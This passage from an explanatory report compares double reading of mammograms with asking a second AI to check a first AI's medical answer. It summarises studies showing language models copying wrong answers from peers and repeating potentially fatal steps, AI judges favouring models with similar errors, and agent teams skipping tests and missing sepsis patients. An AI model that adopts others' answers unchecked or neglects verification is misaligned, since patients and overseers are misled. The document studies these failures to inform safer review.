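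An English trial from 2006 and 2007 changed fewer things at once, though it used much older software. It compared double reading with a single reader aided by computer marks, without sorting women by risk. According to the review *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, the two methods found almost the same number of cancers, 7.02 per 1,000 with the marks and 7.06 with two readers. But the single reader recalled more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4% for double reading.

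### How the AI changes where radiologists look

An eye-tracking experiment in Gommers's thesis shows how visible AI support changes the way radiologists read mammograms. Twelve Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms, half from women with cancer, first without the AI and then, at least 52 days later, with it. In the second reading, they saw the AI's risk category as soon as they opened each case and could press a button to see its marks.

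With the AI, the radiologists looked directly at less of the breast (9.5% of its area, down from 11.1%) and spent longer on the cancers (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4). They missed cancers in 115 readings rather than 165, although the rise in sensitivity fell just short of statistical significance. When the AI rated a mammogram as low risk, they finished it about five seconds sooner.

Searching less of the image could be dangerous if the AI has missed something. The experiment could not test this properly, because the AI had not rated any of the 75 cancers as low risk. But the case of a 50-year-old woman with cancer, whose mammogram the AI rated as intermediate risk, illustrates the danger. Eight of the 12 radiologists recalled her when they read without the AI, but only four did when they could see its rating.

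### When the AI is wrong

Radiologists show automation bias when they follow a machine's suggestion even though their own judgement would have been better. Dratsch and colleagues studied this in 2023 by giving radiologists AI suggestions for the BI-RADS category, some of which were wrong. According to a summary by de Vries and colleagues, the wrong suggestions swayed radiologists at every level of experience, especially the least experienced.

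Gommers later tested nine Dutch radiologists on another 150 mammograms, deliberately including many on which the AI did badly. The AI counted as wrong if it gave a cancer a score below 43 out of 100 or a healthy woman a score of 43 or more. Each radiologist read every mammogram three times, in three conditions:

- Without the AI.
- With the AI's risk category in view and its marks available at the press of a button.
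- With the category and all the marks in view from the start.

The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a radiologist gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen woman with cancer than to a randomly chosen healthy woman. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| | No AI | Marks on request | Marks shown at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (102 mammograms) | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
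| AI wrong (48 mammograms) | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| All 150 | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.829 |

The AI made the radiologists more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and both effects were too large to be due to chance. Even without the AI, radiologists scored worse than guessing on the mammograms the AI got wrong, because the cancers looked harmless and many of the healthy breasts looked suspicious.

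The percentages in the thesis imply that the AI gave only nine of the cancers a low score. With nine radiologists, that makes 81 chances to find a cancer the AI had missed. The radiologists succeeded 22 times without the AI, 16 times with marks on request and 10 times with all the marks in view. With so few cancers, these differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

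In normal screening the AI would be wrong less often than in this test, so the average benefit should be larger. But rarer errors might be more dangerous, since radiologists who seldom see the AI make a mistake have less reason to check it. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because the radiologists saw far more AI errors than they would at work.

Experience seems to protect radiologists only partly from the AI's errors. In the eye-tracking experiment, radiologists with less than ten years of screening experience gained as much from the AI as more experienced ones, but that result concerns the AI's help, not its errors. Results from the experiment with more wrong answers were not broken down by experience.

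A single radiologist who follows a more accurate AI when reading mammograms will usually improve, but in a pair of readers, following the AI makes shared mistakes more common, as anchoring on a colleague does. This fits *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, a simulation of Australian screening in which automation bias improved the results of single readers but worsened those of programmes with several readers.

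### Radiologists can also be too sceptical

In the French experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, four radiologists acted as second readers and saw marks made by either an AI or another radiologist. They were more likely to correct a mistake if an AI had made it. When the first readings were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was an AI.

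This may be because the AI's mistakes were easier to spot, rather than because the radiologists distrusted it. Many of its false alarms were harmless calcium deposits. The second readers rejected 63% of the AI's false alarms over large deposits, but only 21% of those over benign masses. The statistical model adjusted for whether the first reading was wrong, but not for how obvious the error was.

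The second readers also dismissed 13 correct marks from the AI and none from a human first reader. Most of these cancers were small masses or faint differences between the breasts. Knowing who had made the marks made no clear difference, since seven of the 13 dismissals happened when the second readers knew the source and six when they did not. The final decisions were less accurate overall with the AI as first reader (80.8% correct, compared with 85.0% with a human), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms.

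### Judging first and looking afterwards

If radiologists recorded a verdict before seeing the AI's, the AI could no longer influence their first search of the image. Its verdict might still change their minds afterwards, and they might also become attached to their own verdict and reject good advice.

Gommers's comparison of marks on request with marks shown at once did not test this, because the AI's risk category was on the screen from the moment the radiologists opened the case. They always knew roughly what the AI had concluded before they judged a mammogram. The comparison found no difference in overall accuracy, which shows only that delaying the marks is not enough to improve it. Gommers calls for research on hiding the category as well. Seven of the nine radiologists preferred to see the marks only on request, and three of those seven would have liked the category hidden until then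 too.

*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, a study of older detection software, came closer to the full procedure. Readers first examined the mammograms and noted any abnormalities. They then opened the computer's prompts, looked again at the marked areas and recorded anything new. This order ensures that the reader has searched the whole image without help, but it does not stop them from changing their first verdict afterwards.

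Wrong AI advice can still mislead readers who have already reached their own verdict. In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, some of the pathology experts followed the AI to the wrong side of the 25% threshold even though they had made their own estimates two weeks earlier. They may have forgotten many of those estimates, however, and readers could be more likely to keep to a verdict they recorded moments before.

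The trials with an unseen AI apply the same order to a whole programme. Radiologists in Stockholm and Germany finished their own readings before anyone looked at the AI's. A wrong "normal" from the AI therefore could not stop them from flagging a cancer or shorten their search in the first two readings, though the AI's mistakes can still influence the discussion that follows.

The London results show that good advice can be rejected at that later stage. They do not show that committing to a verdict makes people stubborn, because the arbitrators were reviewing other readers' verdicts. In Stockholm, too, the radiologists at consensus were often not the ones who had first read the mammogram. The French second readers dismissed some of the AI's correct marks even though they had not recorded a verdict before seeing them. Radiologists evidently reject good advice from an AI even when they have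 no earlier verdict of their own to defend, and it is uncertain how much more often they would reject it if they had one.

Programmes could keep the blinded first readings and change how they handle the AI's flags. Warren and colleagues suggest recalling women without arbitration when the AI is very confident, or offering some groups an earlier follow-up. They also suggest letting the AI use previous mammograms and showing how confident it is about each mark. The London arbitrators saw only boxes around suspicious areas, without scores, so they could not tell a strong warning from a marginal one.

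## Does a second AI that sees the first AI's answer check it or repeat it?

A second AI that sees the first one's answer often adopts it, sometimes giving up a better answer of its own. A user who wants to know whether the first answer is right learns more by asking the second AI without showing it that answer. Comparing the two answers exposes only the errors that the AIs don't share, and language models share many. But the second AI has to see a plan to find mistakes in its details.

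### Two ways to ask

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has had two months of tiredness and painful joints, and it suggests rheumatoid arthritis and a list of tests. She then asks another chatbot for a second opinion. The second chatbot is like an unblinded second reader if she pastes in the first answer and asks whether it is right, and like a blinded one if she gives it only her symptoms.

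In the closest medical experiment, a doctor took the place of the first AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI analysed each case first and the doctor could use its analysis from the start. In the other, the doctor answered alone, then pasted the case and those answers into the AI. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers.

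The AI did not reliably analyze the cases independently. The researchers took 29 cases from each group, matched by case history, and checked how often the AI's "independent" analysis included everything a doctor had proposed.

| | AI had not seen the doctor's answers | AI had seen them |
|---|---|---|
| Included all three of the doctor's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| Included all of the doctor's next steps | 24% | 52% |

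The AI listed five diagnoses and the doctor three, so the AI could repeat the doctor's whole list and still add two of its own. Everett and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and it covered only two case histories, but the gap in diagnoses is too large to be due to chance.

Doctors scored 75% without the AI, 82% when it gave the second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The AI alone scored 87%. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, although doctors did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first. They may have done better only because they followed an AI that scored higher than they did. Neither group had the doctor and the AI each judge the case alone, so the trial cannot show what blinding both would achieve.

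### Good and bad answers both spread

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how seeing a clinician's reasoning affects an AI's accuracy. The researchers gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 versions of eight language models. Each model first listed possible diagnoses from the case alone. It then saw the case together with a clinician's reasoning, which either included the right diagnosis or left it out.

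Good reasoning raised the share of lists containing the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and misleading reasoning lowered it by 5.4 points. On these averages, a model would do better if it saw the clinician's reasoning, provided that reasoning included the right diagnosis more than about one time in five. But the gain is poor evidence that the model checks the reasoning, because it could improve just by copying the clinician's list. The clinician would then learn nothing from the second opinion.

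Misleading reasoning harmed some models much more than others. With it, GPT-4o included the right diagnosis 29.8 percentage points less often. GPT-5's rate fell by 10.4 points when it answered without first working through the case in writing, and by 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected.

The misleading plans included steps that reviewing doctors had rated as potentially fatal, and even the more resistant models repeated some of them. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these steps, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro 11%.

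### How often models change their answers

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (2026), Hussain and Nielbo measured switching in both directions. They tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on questions from three standard tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GPQA (difficult science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each model answered a question alone, then answered it again after the researchers told it what other models had supposedly answered.

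| | Right to wrong, one wrong peer | Right to wrong, four wrong peers | Wrong to right, all peers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 11.2% | 22.8% | 59.6% |
| GPQA | 36.5% | 54.8% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA | 42.5% | 71.0% | 94.3% |

The first column shows the case closest to a second opinion. After seeing a single wrong answer from another model, the model abandoned between a ninth and two fifths of its correct answers.

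The models switched to right answers more often than to wrong ones, but this doesn't necessarily show that they could tell the difference. The switches to right answers, in the last column, come from questions the models had got wrong alone, where they presumably knew less and had less reason to keep their own answer. Some of the right answers they gave up were also lucky guesses. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at right answers that a model had kept when one peer contradicted it. Four wrong peers still overturned 15% of these on MMLU and 34% on GPQA.

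More accurate models switched to their peers' answers less often, but larger models did not. On MMLU, when four peers were wrong, models abandoned between 1.8% and 83.7% of their right answers, depending on the model. A user who doesn't know how a particular AI behaves can't assume that it will keep a right answer after seeing a wrong one.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested conformed to other participants' answers. The models conformed most when the suggested answer was close to their own, and hardly at all when it was very different. A second AI may therefore be less likely to reject a wrong diagnosis that fits most of the symptoms than an absurd one.

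### Resisting an answer is not the same as checking it

An AI may keep its own answer without having checked the other one. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models a wrong answer from seven supposed peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time. The rate was 16.4% when the researchers told the model that it and the peers were all in "Group Blue", and 4.2% when they said the peers were in "Group Green" instead. The colours had no bearing on who was right, so the models must have rejected many of the wrong answers because of the group label.

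Models also adopted the wrong answer more often when it was labelled as coming from other AI assistants (17.4% of the time) than from humans (11.8%). Telling a second AI that the first answer came from an AI could therefore make it more likely to agree.

Instructions to stand firm have a similar weakness. Hussain and Nielbo tested five prompts meant to make models harder to sway. Every prompt that clearly helped models keep right answers also made them less likely to accept corrections. With the strongest published prompt, an instruction to reflect on the answer, models kept 7.9 more right answers per 100 on MMLU but accepted 15.3 fewer corrections per 100. Hussain and Nielbo wrote one of the five prompts themselves to avoid this trade-off, but it also failed.

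Working through the question before answering was the only method that sometimes helped models both keep right answers and accept corrections. In mathematics and the physical sciences, where a model can often derive the answer, models that did this kept 7.2 more right answers per 100 and accepted 9.6 more corrections. It made no clear difference in subjects that depend on recall. Diagnosis requires both recall and reasoning, because a doctor has to remember which diseases cause a symptom and then work out which one fits the other findings. Reasoning first may help with some medical questions and not with others.

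Asking an AI whether the first answer influenced it is not a reliable test either. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), researchers questioned Llama 3 70B about 254 answers it had given under pressure from peers. It both admitted the influence and offered to change its answer in only 129 cases. The pathologists who said that first diagnoses did not influence them were similarly unreliable.

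### Debate adds little to a vote

In a multi-agent debate, several AIs answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again, often for several rounds. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared this with a simple vote among five copies of a model that had not seen one another's answers. On average across seven tests, the vote did better than debate with both of the small models in their main comparison. These are the results for questions in professional medicine:

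| Correct answers | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 78.7% | 74.4% |
| Vote of five, no debate | 79.4% | 82.0% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 80.5% | 78.7% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 80.5% | 74.6% |

Five rounds of debate erased nearly all of the Llama copies' gain from the vote. The Qwen copies did better with debate, but only by about three questions.

Choi and colleagues explain the weak results with a mathematical model in which each agent treats every answer it sees as equally good evidence. On average, shifts towards the right answer then cancel out shifts away from it, as in the earlier example of two pathologists. Debate can help only if agents are more easily persuaded by right answers than by wrong ones.

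Wrong majorities are the main danger. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that started in a correct majority gave the right answer more than 97% of the time, but a wrong majority made agents less able to correct themselves.

A model's answers vary a little from one run to the next, and a vote among copies of the model removes some of this random error. But if most of the copies make the same mistake, the vote confirms it, as a vote among pathologists did when most of them under-diagnosed the same moles.

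### Reviewing in a fresh session, and with a different model

A reviewer has to read the first answer, but not the conversation that led to it. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether leaving out that conversation helps. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical writing and presentation scripts, then had the model that wrote the pieces review them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors the reviewer found with the share of its complaints that were correct.

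The clearest result is that asking the same AI to review again in the same session made its reviews worse. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, while a second review in that session scored 21.7%. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, which is not significantly better than the single review.

Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) adds reviewers from other developers. Two fresh reviews by the original model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one fresh review by the original model and one by a different model together found 56.7%. Some of that gain may have come from using a better reviewer, because two reviews by the strongest outside model did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair. A cheaper outside model scored no higher than the original model reviewing its own work.

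All the reviewers missed many errors, and none of the material was medical. Song also could not verify some of the records for the original model. Still, a review by a capable model from another developer seems a better use of a second request than another review by the same model.

### Errors that blinding cannot expose

Two AIs can give the same wrong answer without either having seen the other's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

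Models from the same developer shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even those from different developers. A user who picks the two best AIs available may therefore get two that make many of the same errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that allows for accuracy:

Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

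Observed agreement is the chance that the two models choose the same option. Expected agreement is that chance if the models were just as accurate but their errors were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options. A similarity of 0 means that the models agree no more than their accuracy implies, and 1 is the maximum. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models only with models from other developers, and still found that more accurate models were more similar to others at their accuracy level.

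Goel and colleagues found that similarity between models was only slightly higher on harder questions. This weakens the objection that accurate models' errors are bound to overlap because only the hardest or most misleading questions are left for them to get wrong. Mistakes in the answer key can also look like shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of numerical estimates, flagged 5.5% of its questions for possible mistakes in the key, but removing those questions changed the shared error only slightly.

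In the same study, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so two copies of one model do not amount to two readers. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.59. Asking a different model is clearly better than asking the same one twice, but the second answer is still far from independent of the first.

Adding more models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user would not have known which one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 frontier models were all wrong on about 3% of questions,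 far more often than expected from the correlations between pairs of models.

Shared errors also make an AI worse at critiquing another AI's answers. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' answers as right or wrong without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If the second AI holds the same false belief as the first, it will not correct the error.

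A less similar second reader can help, but only if it is accurate enough. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), AI judges chose the better of two responses. Errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers, but at only 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight one. However, the open-weight judges were less accurate, so they would raise more false alarms. The same trade-off between similarity and accuracy applies to pairs of radiologists.

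### What agreement between two AIs is worth

An invented example shows how shared errors and copying affect what a user can learn when two AIs agree. Suppose each AI answers 80% of four-option questions correctly. In the second row of the table, their errors have a correlation of 0.4, and when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time. In the third row, the second AI also copies the first one's answer in 30% of cases, about the average effect of one wrong peer across Hussain and Nielbo's three tests.

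| | The two AIs agree | Agreed answers that are wrong | First AI's errors exposed by a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, unrelated errors | 65% | 2% | 93% |
| Blind, shared errors | 77% | 8% | 69% |
| Second AI sometimes copies the first | 84% | 12% | 48% |

A single answer is wrong 20% of the time, and in every row an agreed answer is wrong less often than that. But a user who assumed that the two AIs' errors were unrelated would expect an agreed answer to be wrong 2% of the time, when the actual figure is 8% with blinding and 12% without it. Copying makes agreement more common and less informative, as Kerr's study found for pathologists. It also leaves more than half of the first AI's errors undetected.

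Disagreement between the AIs is more useful than agreement. In the second row, they disagree on 23% of questions, and the first AI is wrong on well over half of those.

### When each AI leaves the checking to another

An AI may also check less because it is one of several working on a task. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked AI agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the cost per patient low, but doing both was impossible. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight others running on the same model.

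The teams' programs missed more patients with sepsis than the single agents' programs did. The gap in the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, about 35 points with two of the company's other models, and five points or less with another two.

Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem if they noticed it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. In a second task, building a news recommender, the gap was smaller and the same behaviours explained less of it. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task.

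Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any agent's work, and to give all the agents the safety goals in writing.

A second opinion is a different task because both AIs answer the whole question, so the study doesn't show that a second AI will check a diagnosis less carefully because another AI has already given one. The study is still a reason to tell an AI critic that it is responsible for the whole answer, including the diagnosis the plan depends on, and a reason not to assume that several AIs in a conversation will check one another.

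### How far the comparison with medicine holds

Double reading and AI second opinions share two problems, anchoring and the errors that blinding cannot remove. The correlations between frontier AI judges are no higher than the rough estimates given earlier for pairs of radiologists, but the tasks are too different for a proper comparison. In forecasting, where a direct comparison is easier, AI errors seem more correlated than human ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

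An AI can judge the same case twice without remembering the first time, whereas Elmore's pathologists had to wait at least a year between readings. A user or hospital can ask the second AI once without the first AI's answer and once with it, in separate sessions, for little more than the cost of one request. If the second AI's answer changes, seeing the first AI's answer is the likely reason, although it takes a few repeats to rule out the model's ordinary variation between runs.

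Repeated runs of the same model are useful even though they are not separate opinions. Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. With this filter, models repeated 5.3% of potentially fatal steps on average, down from 32.1%. Some of the copying evidently varied enough between runs for a majority vote to remove it.

AI answers are also harder to compare than recall decisions, because they may run to several pages of diagnoses, tests and doses. If a second AI answers blind and proposes different tests, the difference does not show whether the first plan was wrong. A reviewer has to read the first plan to find that it includes a drug the patient is allergic to, so some of the review has to be unblinded.

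Finally, the two AIs depend on the same description of the case. Two radiologists can each notice something in a mammogram that nobody has pointed out, but if the woman with painful joints does not mention a recent tick bite, neither AI can take it into account. After reading the first answer, she may also emphasise the symptoms that fit rheumatoid arthritis. It would be safer to give the second AI the description she wrote before she saw any diagnosis.

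### Arranging an AI second opinion

The evidence favours having the second AI answer blind, then compare the two answers, then write a critique. The experiments tested these steps separately and mostly outside medicine, so support for the full sequence is inferred from results for each step.

For the blind answer, the second AI should receive the facts of the case and nothing about the first AI's conclusion, because Everett's trial shows that telling an AI to ignore an answer is not enough. A capable model from a different developer is the best choice. The user should save both answers before either AI sees the other's.

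The second AI can then read the first answer and look for specific faults, such as a symptom that the diagnosis does not explain or a test that could be dangerous. If it changes its diagnosis, the user should see both versions and the reason for the change. A good reason would be a new fact or a calculation that the user can check, not the first AI's confidence. Hussain and Nielbo found that models were less likely to adopt an answer when their peers said they were certain.

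When a user wants only the best single answer and does not need to know whether the two AIs agree, it may be reasonable to show the second AI a first answer that is generally reliable. Lopez and colleagues found larger gains from good reasoning than losses from bad reasoning. Telling the second AI that the first answer is uncertain also helps. In their tests of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, signals that the clinician was unsure recovered the accuracy lost to misleading reasoning and kept the benefit of good reasoning. But the result is better treated as a revised first opinion than as confirmation.

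A third AI is a weak arbitrator when the first two disagree, because it is likely to share errors with one or both of them. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and Chen (2026) had three different models debate questions and found that when the models split, the minority was right about a quarter of the time. Siding with the majority is therefore better than choosing at random, but it still leaves a lot of error for a serious diagnosis. A third AI would be more useful for identifying an examination or test that could distinguish the two diagnoses.

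For medical decisions, the arbitrator should normally be a doctor who can examine the patient and order that test. Everett's trial gives some support for this. Doctors first answered alone, then read the AI's analysis, and their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They were comparing the AI's answer with their own judgement, which most patients cannot do.

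Users should be told how two AIs came to agree. If the second AI had already seen the first answer, "two AIs agree" is misleading, and it is more accurate to say that the second AI reviewed the first answer and found no fault. If neither saw the other's answer, the user should be told whether they were copies of the same model, and that even different models often make the same mistake. If two AIs suggested rheumatoid arthritis without seeing each other's answers, the woman with painful joints could reasonably ask her doctor about it, but she would still need the blood tests.
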